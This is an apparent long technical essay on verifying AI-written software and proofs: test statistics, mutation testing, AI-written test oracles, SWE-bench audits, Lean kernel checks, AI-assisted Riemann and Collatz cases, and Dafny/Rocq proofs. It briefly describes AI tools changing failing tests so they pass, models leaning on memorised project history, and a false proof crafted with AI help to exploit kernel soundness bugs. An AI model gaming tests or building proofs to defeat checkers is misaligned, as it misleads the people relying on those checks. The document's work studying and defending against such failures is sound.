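
By this rule, 3,000 passes support a failure rate below 0.1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million passes. If exactly one of the n inputs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. After the programmer fixes that fault, the count has to restart with fresh inputs, because passing the old ones shows only that the fix worked on them.

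The 95% means that a program with a failure rate at or above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of the programs that pass are below the bound, because that share also depends on how many of the tested programs were below it to begin with. If nearly every program an AI system writes fails 2% of the time, most of the few that pass all 300 tests will also fail 2% of the time.

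The rule holds only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. For example, a sorting program that loses duplicates will almost certainly pass 300 tests, or even 300,000, if each test is a list of ten whole numbers drawn at random from about four billion possibilities. Such a list contains a duplicate only about once in a hundred million tries. The same program will fail on nearly every list from a shop that sorts its orders by date, because the shop has several orders on most days.

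Property-based testing libraries and fuzzers favour awkward inputs, such as empty lists and repeated values. This helps them find faults, but their passes can't be used in the 3/n rule, because awkward inputs are more common in the tests than in use. Nor can passes on 300 examples that a programmer chose by hand. To estimate a failure rate, a team can sample from a log of real inputs, provided it has a reliable oracle for each one. The estimate stops applying if the users change, and it never applies to an attacker, who can submit the one input in a million that fails.

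### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Ma and colleagues used to judge specifications, can judge a set of tests in the same way. Each faulty copy of the program is a *mutant*, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. Suppose a website admits a visitor if "age >= 18", and a mutation tool changes this to "age > 18":

| Age tried | Original: age >= 18 | Mutant: age > 18 |
|---|---|---|
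| 17 | refused | refused |
| 18 | admitted | refused |
| 19 | admitted | admitted |

Only a test at exactly 18 can distinguish the two programs. If the tests use only 12 and 40, the mutant survives, which shows the programmer that no test checks the boundary. This can happen even when the tests cover every statement and branch. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. Mutation testing mostly takes machine time. A simple tool needs about 17 hours to run a two-minute test suite on 500 mutants.

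A high mutation score shows that the tests fail when the program is changed, but not that the program was correct to begin with. Suppose an AI system writes "age > 18" when it should have written "age >= 18", along with a test that requires an 18-year-old to be refused. The mutation tool changes ">" to ">=", the test fails, and the tool counts the mutant as killed. The score is perfect even though the test fails when the bug is fixed.

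In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined 6,066 faulty AI-written programs, choosing the hardest fault for each task and model. They drew sets of tests from a pool of AI-written ones and counted how many faults each set *triggered*, meaning that some input made the faulty program's output differ from a reference program's. Sets chosen for their mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults, compared with 32.9% for statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. On these faults, mutation score was no better for selecting tests than the two coverage measures, although it takes more computation.

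Most mutation tools change a symbol or two, but language models can plant more realistic faults. Yu and colleagues had a model alter the correct fixes in SWE-bench Verified to make them subtly wrong while still passing the existing tests. A model then wrote new tests to catch the faulty versions. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed either these tests or others added to cover code the original tests had missed. Language models decided which altered fixes were wrong, so some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. Ma and colleagues' AI audit overturned an even larger share of Claude's passing patches on the same benchmark.

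### When AI writes the tests

The tests that Hamidi and colleagues studied triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%. In the remaining cases, the tests tried an input that produced a wrong output but did not flag it. The researchers attribute this to the tests' oracles (their expected results), because a model that can see the faulty program tends to treat the program's behaviour as intended. When the researchers hid the program and had models write new expected results from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 points on average.

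*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty Java program that missed a match it should have found. The program used Java's standard comparison, which treats two types of text object, String and StringBuilder, as different even when they contain the same characters. A model given this program wrote a test that required the wrong result.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs and asked five models for tests under different conditions. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation in which it had produced the faulty code, and about 25% when it started afresh with only the task description. Giving a model both the code and the description worked barely better than giving it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step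 didn't help.

The difference most likely arose because the models copied expected answers from the faulty code. More thorough execution doesn't explain it, since the tests ran about 95% of the lines or more in both conditions. The experiment doesn't show how often a model independently makes the same mistake twice, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not have one model test another's code. Even without the code, the models' tests missed 75% of the faults. Repeated mistakes of this kind may explain some of those misses, and weak tests the rest.

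Both studies used mostly small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and excluded easy faults, so their detection rates are much lower than a team should expect on ordinary bugs. The gap between 14% and 1–2% may also reflect how the tools handled failing tests. Both studies used a tool that has the model correct its own invalid tests, but Konstantinou and colleagues let it correct only tests that did not compile. A tool that also changes tests because they fail can erase the evidence of a fault.

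A model should write the tests from the task description in a fresh session, preferably before the code exists. A person should then read the expected results. Reading them takes less time than reading the program, and they are the part of the tests where the models did worst.

A count of test files is poor evidence of how much the tests check. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in open-source projects and found weak explicit checks or none in 80.2% of them. This doesn't mean that four in five tests are worthless, because some changes to a test file only adjust its set-up.

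### Changes that pass the tests but aren't fit to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of people who maintain the software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. Of the AI-written changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work.

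The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers judged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests unfit to merge. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

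The maintainers rejected some of the passing changes because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour cannot detect. A team that cares only whether the program works would have accepted some of this second group, so the rejected half were not all faulty.

The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting and feedback could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

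The 68% human baseline is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap was widening over time. The trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Tests that reject correct work

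OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI chose 138 problems from the benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138. The tests for 35.5% of the problems required details that a correct solution didn't need, and those for another 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention.

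One problem concerns pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the problem description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. Another problem comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The tests check all three, although the description covers only one.

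The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it deliberately chose for their difficulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid work on only one of 27 issues. With so few issues, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 16%.

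Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering a project from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests require an "edit_only" option that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had introduced the option around version 4.1, which suggests that the model had seen the project's later history in training. A correct solution from a model without that knowledge would probably have failed the tests.

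OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true number may be higher because the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed as closely.

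The audit of SWE-bench Pro found that some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the description, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review by AI agents. A team that uses AI to audit its tests might therefore find overly strict tests more reliably than weak ones.

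Both errors arise because the tests in these benchmarks come from real projects, where a developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix. The developer didn't need the tests to accept other correct solutions or to reject every plausible wrong one. Adding tests catches more wrong solutions but can also cause more correct ones to be rejected, as Wu and colleagues found in their review of earlier studies. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by having a model look for new tests that depended on details of the project's own fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and make them more general. They also ran the new tests on altered fixes that the models judged still correct, and loosened any test that rejected one.

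## Checking a machine-written mathematical proof

A program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. A mathematical proof covers every case, even when there are infinitely many, provided that each step is correct. Other mathematicians used to check the steps, which can take months for a difficult paper. With a proof assistant, a computer checks them, but people still have to confirm that it checked the right theorem and that nothing interfered with the check.

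### How a proof assistant works

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line gives the theorem's name, "swap", and its statement, that a + b = b + a for any two natural numbers a and b. The second line is the *proof object*, an expression that a computer can check.

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type Nat, short for natural number. A statement is also a type, and anything of that type is a proof of the statement. Nat.add_comm, from Lean's library, works like a function that takes two numbers and returns a proof that adding them in either order gives the same result. The proof kernel works out that the type of the second line is "a + b = b + a". This matches the statement in the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

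The comparison is very literal. If the second line were "Nat.add_comm b a", its type would be "b + a = a + b". A human reader would accept this, but the kernel rejects it because the two sides are swapped. Nat.add_comm has its own proof object, which the kernel checks in the same way. The chain of proofs ends at the definitions of numbers and addition, the rules of logic and any axioms the proofs use.

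People rarely write long proof objects by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that run small programs to build the object. In an example from De Moura, Lean's creator, a tactic tries to prove the false claim that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 leaves it unchanged. The tactic reduces this goal to "False", and Lean reports it as unsolved. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a wrong one, because the kernel checks whatever object the tactic produces. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, see this as the reason Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics. The kernel checks an object the same way whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced it.

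### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The kernel settles only whether the statement in the file follows from the axioms in the file. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an AI system, has more to do:

1. Read the statement and every definition it depends on.
2. List the axioms and look for gaps.
3. Export the proof to an inert file, which contains data but no code that can run.
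4. Check that file with several kernels that different people have written.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person must first judge whether the Lean statement correctly translates the conjecture named in the title. A statement that looks right can still be wrong if it relies on a bad definition. If a file defines "prime" to mean "odd", the kernel will accept a proof that 9 is prime.

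In a 2025 case in the Lean community's archives, someone presented a file as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it stated something else and relied on added axioms. The author admitted rushing it out as a sketch and announced a new version that would prove the hypothesis, "not just" define it. Lean compiles a definition of a conjecture without requiring a proof, because defining a statement doesn't claim that it is true.

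In December 2025, Jason Rute urged the Lean community to publish clear targets for AI-written proofs. He wanted these to be "challenge files" that import nothing outside Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A challenge file states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the submission proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs verifies its entries this way. SafeVerify, an alternative listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, compares the compiled versions of the challenge file and the submission.

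For the second step, the command "#print axioms" lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Mathlib relies on three standard ones. Roughly, they allow a mathematician to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat objects as equal once they have been declared equivalent. Any other axiom may be the hard part of the proof, assumed instead of proved. The word "sorry" marks a gap, and any result that depends on it remains unproved. Noze also warns about "native_decide", a tactic that uses compiled code for part of the work, which means trusting Lean's compiler as well.

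The third step is necessary because Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and a proof file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one Lean proof, warns that malicious code anywhere in the package could spoil the verification or destroy files. An export contains only the finished definitions, statements and proof objects, so a separate kernel can read it without running any of the author's code. Making the export still requires running that code once, so comparator does this inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can access. Users can lose this protection, though. In a sample run on Reservoir, the sandbox wasn't available on the author's Mac, so the tool printed a warning and continued without it.

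### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, which contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading the library at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

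The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. In a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct. Both the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the statement. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked that the problem was correctly formulated, that the code compiled, that the theorem proved was the intended one, and that the proof was valid.

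The formal statement of the hypothesis was unusually easy to check because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added it along with the theory of the zeta function. They did this before October 2026, when Alpöge says serious work on the proof began, so nobody had tailored the definition to suit the proof. They had also used their theory to prove a known theorem about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if they had defined the functions wrongly. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested whether the proof could yield statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test that would probably have exposed a subtly wrong definition.

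Sutherland published a log of the technical checks. All the files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes. Another checker, Lean4Lean, at first failed on five files because they exceeded a step limit, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Dozens of other people rebuilt the library without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

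Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a much stronger guarantee than a record of passing tests, but it still depends on other software and hardware. Some kernel has to check the proof about the checker, the compiler has to translate the checker correctly, and the computer has to run it correctly. Lean's rules must also be consistent. Logicians have shown that they are if ordinary set theory remains consistent with certain very large infinite sets added. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption, but no program can remove the need for it.

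The certification came before all the planned checks had finished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Lean's official kernel was still checking the full export on 22 November. That run repeated earlier checks, since Lean passes each theorem to its kernel during compilation and the files had also passed a separate replay one by one. The verified theorems include a generalised form of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families.

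Two months earlier, in September 2026, Claude had produced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formalisation took 11 days and was about 13 million lines long. Checking that it proves the right theorem is even easier than for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. In both cases, how much a person had to read depended on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

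### The false proof that passed two kernels

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI help. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a copy of Nanoda about a week old accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False". In logic, any statement follows from a false one, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" will accept a proof of anything. This kind of fault is called a *soundness bug*.

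The developers' account, which skybrian posts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes two bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in an older version of Nanoda. Lean's kernel dropped part of one unusual kind of definition without checking that part. Nanoda did check it, but the older version failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. The disproof got past both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel dropped contained an expression that the old Nanoda would accept.

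Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the Lean bug, because other parts of the software check the definition before the kernel receives it. To trigger it, a file has to contain a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Exporting the proof prevents such a program from running during the check, but it would not have helped, because the export still includes the bad definition. Comparator was therefore vulnerable too, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release notes.

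The developers fixed the bug within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released the fix the same day. Nanoda's fix was already about a week old, so anyone who had checked Kumar's file with an up-to-date copy would have caught the problem. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these, which would explain why two people found two of them at about the same time.

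### Whether kernels fail independently

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several kernels. Programmers have written them in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The two bugs in the Collatz case were indeed unrelated, but the false proof still passed.

If two kernels each accept one in a thousand wrong proofs and their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation applies to wrong proofs that arrive at random, such as those containing honest mistakes, but not to a proof that a person or AI system has built to get past both kernels. Such a proof can succeed only if a single file can exploit a bug in each kernel, but if one can, the rarity of such files offers little protection against a determined search.

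The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is reasonable, since a second kernel makes a false proof harder to build and a third would make it harder still. But one case isn't enough to tell how much harder, and the added protection presumably shrinks as AI systems get better at finding bugs.

Kernels can also share a bug because they share a design. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove properties of the checker. The project exposed a soundness bug. But the part of Lean4Lean that handles the definitions in the Collatz case closely follows the official kernel's design, so it had the same bug as the official kernel in that case. Using Lean4Lean as the only second checker, without Nanoda, would therefore have added little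 independent checking for that bug.

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, shows how often checkers accept invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it was running 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Their names suggest that some are variants of one another, but the six seem to include at least four separate designs.

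Some checkers in the arena also fail to accept valid proofs. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, while con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict on six of them. False rejections are annoying but much less dangerous here than false acceptances, because another kernel can settle whether the proof is valid. A second check is also quick. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, Nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker in the arena takes just over a minute.

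A perfect score on the 97 invalid proofs shows mainly that a checker avoids mistakes somebody has already thought of. The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron are more useful against an attacker, because they cover bugs nobody has discovered yet. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass con-leche, con-ron, Nanoda and the official kernel, all after the summer's repairs.

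### Bugs that AI helped to find

The Collatz bug was one of several found in Lean that summer. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file, Lean released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways of making Lean accept a bad proof, and the bug did not affect people who used comparator.

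The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof, and most of the rest add checks as a precaution. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as Nanoda. The Lean Focused Research Organization also promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

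Five soundness bugs turned up in under three weeks partly because people were looking harder, with better tools. Each repair removes one way for a false proof to pass. The bugs did little harm to existing mathematics. Most of them need a file built to exploit them, and an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

A fault outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in one of Lean's basic functions for cutting up text while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines that Lean's editor misleadingly marks with blue ticks. The kernel was not at fault, but anyone who relied on the ticks was also trusting much of Lean outside it. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the one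 with the August repairs.

### What a checked proof does not provide

Alpöge acknowledges that he does not yet fully understand the proof he published. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that the argument uses methods from outside his field. His work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. In the letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects others to simplify the argument massively, probably very soon. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians.

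This work matters because mathematicians use the ideas in a proof to attack other problems, as well as to establish that a theorem is true. A kernel doesn't identify which of the 17 million lines contain those ideas, and it accepts a pointless detour as readily as an elegant step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A kernel can't speed up any of these very much.

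Formal proofs can be easier to follow with a *blueprint*, a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers with a few free hours could pick one statement from the blueprint and prove it. That blueprint was made before most of the proofs, whereas for a huge AI-written library, somebody has to work out the blueprint afterwards.

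A checked proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his dealings with OpenAI and his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Both projects relied on Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean's kernel could confirm the theorems in both, but it could not determine how much either project drew on the other or on earlier work. The imports at the top of a Lean file list the libraries the proof uses, but not the papers the model was trained on or whose approach it followed.

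Mathematicians have begun to respond to these problems together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* bases its recommendations on the shared values of mathematical research. The Next Web reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of computer-checked mathematics, has praised it. For now, people who know the literature have to trace the ideas in an AI-written proof back to their sources.

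## Proving that software meets its specification

A program proof shows that, for every input meeting the precondition, the program finishes and its output meets the postcondition. For decades such proofs took so much expert labour that very few programs had one. AI systems now write them with a small fraction of that labour, but people still have to decide what to prove and what to assume.

### A proof of a short loop

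This program adds up the first n numbers in a list a. The language is Dafny, which has a built-in verifier:

```
method Sum(a: seq<int>, n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n <= |a|
  ensures s == Total(a, n)
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == Total(a, i)
  {
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition that n must lie between 0 and |a|, the length of the list. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which defines the right answer using a separate function, Total. Total(a, 0) is 0, and Total(a, k + 1) is Total(a, k) + a[k], with list positions starting at zero. For the list 4, 7, 2, the totals are 0, 4, 11 and 13.

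The loop may run any number of times, so nobody can check each pass separately. The programmer instead supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n, and that s is the total of the first i numbers. The verifier then needs proofs of five smaller claims, called *proof obligations*:

1. The invariant holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, n is at least 0 by the precondition, and Total(a, 0) is 0.
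2. Each pass preserves it. If s equals Total(a, i), adding a[i] gives Total(a, i + 1), and i also rises by one. The pass began with i below n, so the new i is at most n.
3. The program never reads beyond the list. It reads a[i] only when i is below n, and n is at most the length.
4. The postcondition holds at the end. The loop stops once i is no longer below n, and the invariant keeps i from exceeding n. So i equals n, and s equals Total(a, n).
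5. The loop does end, because n − i falls by one on each pass.

A true invariant can still be too weak. Suppose the programmer had written 0 <= i <= |a| instead of 0 <= i <= n. For a list of five numbers with n = 3, this weaker invariant allows the loop to end with i = 5 and s equal to the total of all five numbers. The program never reaches that state, but the verifier works only from the invariant and can't rule it out. It therefore rejects a correct program, and the programmer has to strengthen the invariant, not change the code.

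The proof also depends on the range of integers it assumes. Dafny's "int" has no upper limit, whereas many programs use 32-bit integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, also requires proof that no sum exceeds the limit. A precondition on the final total would not be enough, because the running total can exceed the limit first. For example, 2 billion, 2 billion and −2 billion add up to an acceptable 2 billion, but the running total reaches 4 billion after the second number.

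### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus pass each obligation to an automatic solver, which searches for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the obligation is proved. For a loop like this one, the invariant is the only part of the proof that the programmer writes.

On harder programs, the solver may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. Programmers then have to add hints, such as intermediate assertions, stronger invariants or a quantity that shrinks on every pass. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that these hints require knowledge of logic that most developers lack, and proposes using a language model to write them.

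Writing the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq takes more work but allows arguments that an automatic solver would not find.

| | Automatic solver (Dafny, Verus) | Proof assistant (Lean, Rocq) |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the proof | The solver, with hints in the code | A person or an AI system, helped by tactics |
| Typical time to find it | Seconds or minutes, plus time spent on hints | Minutes to days |
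| When it fails | Often a timeout with little explanation | An error at a particular step, with the goal still to be proved |
| Trusted base | The solver and the translation into formulas | The kernel and the formal model of the program |

Early results with AI followed the same order of difficulty. The 2025 vericoding benchmark gave models a formal specification and asked them to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Those figures are now out of date, because by the time of SWE-Proof in 2026, Claude had little trouble proving that its programs met its own specifications, even in Lean. However, many of those specifications did not faithfully capture the intended behavior.

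### The old cost and the new

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists another early success, CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, as Dafny's blog notes.

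AI first helped experts with such proofs and then began to write them without expert help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent completed many difficult steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager". By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) had reported a system called Aria that needed no expert. The researchers tested it on Iris, a framework for proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, where a single lemma (an intermediate theorem) can take a specialist hours or days.

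For each lemma, Kan and colleagues deleted the human proof and kept the statement. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote a new proof, without access to the internet or the project's history, and Rocq checked it. If a step failed, Aria returned the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal, and Claude tried again, up to 30 times. Aria also blocked edits that left gaps or assumed the goal as an axiom, and it stopped any tactic that ran for more than 300 seconds. It also checked that Claude had not dropped or altered a lemma.

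Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. The most retries any lemma needed was 28. The run used about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma. Kan and colleagues used a Claude subscription and do not report a price per proof.

Iris is public, so Claude may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that the new proofs differ from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean. This is better evidence against memorization, though proofs of the same mathematics already existed in Rocq.

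A larger reservation is that people had already chosen the definitions and broken the theory into 4,257 provable statements. The Lean experiment suggests how much the division matters. The three Lean files split the same mathematics into 72 lemmas instead of 49, and Aria proved 90.3% of these smaller lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the originals. A team verifying new software has to find a good division itself.

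Two other comparisons also suggest that AI lowers the cost of verification. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months by hand. *lf-lean*, by the verification company Theorem, describes the translation of all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proof that the translations were correct. People spent about two days on the project. Theorem estimates that the manual work would have taken 2.75 person-years, but nobody tested that estimate by doing the work by hand.

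### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem used LLMs to verify ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough, and that proofs now take little enough work to be a practical alternative. The team avoided much of the work of writing specifications by starting from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzzers on open-source libraries.

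Each fuzz test has an *entry point*, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the test's expected outcome became a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible share of them.

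Claude took a few weeks to complete proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a typical one has about 600,000 (RBC-Ukraine, *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, 2026). Nobody has to read them, for the same reason that nobody had to read the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug, and the project exposed hundreds that testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine lists several:

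- In a decompressor, a counter could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB and with more than 2 GB of memory in use. Fuzzers mostly try short inputs, which probably explains how this one survived.
- One library read outside the permitted range if a program used its files in a particular order.
- There was a vulnerability in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.
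- A logical error allowed a program to get round a restriction on loading files.

Claude patched bugs and then proved the repaired versions. For those libraries, users get the guarantee only if they run the patched code.

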